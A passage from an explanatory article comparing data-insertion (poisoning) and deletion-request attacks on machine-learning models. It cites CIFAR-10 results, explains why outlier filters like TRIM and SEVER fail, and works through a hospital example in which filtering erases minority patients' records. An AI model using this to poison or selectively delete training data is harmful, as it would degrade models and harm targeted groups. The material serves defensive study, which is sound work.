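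Not knowing the training set appears to hinder deletion more than insertion. Cianfarani and Cohen's requester ranked pictures using a separate half of CIFAR-10 and did less harm than random deletion. Jagielski and colleagues' attacker also had only a separate half of CIFAR-10, but still caused the 74% error in one group. The goals differed, since the first attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy and the second wanted to harm a single group. But the second attacker could supply their own records, so they didn't need to find particular ones in the training set.

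An attacker who requests deletions may be able to study the finished model first, whereas one who inserts data has to predict how the model will learn from the new records. However, insertion attacks are easier to repair, because a developer who identifies the inserted records can remove them and still has all the genuine data. After a deletion attack, the missing information may be permanently lost.

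### Can filters for abnormal data help?

Many defences against insertion remove unusual records before training. These filters can catch a −10 among 0s and 1s, but not an extra 0. Mislabelled members of a real group are also hard to catch because their features are normal. Jagielski and colleagues report clear limits to the several filters they tested against their attack, including TRIM, which removes records with a high loss, and SEVER, which removes records that bias the gradients.

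A filter for poisoned data has nothing to find after a deletion attack, because every remaining record is genuine. It can even make the damage worse. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) warns that an algorithm that throws out too many good points ends up in the subtractive setting, where the paper's guarantees no longer hold.

Suppose the hospital filters its data after deleting the records of the 900 minority patients. Of the 49,100 remaining records, only 100 come from the minority. A filter that drops the most unusual 1% removes 491 records, which could include all 100 minority records.
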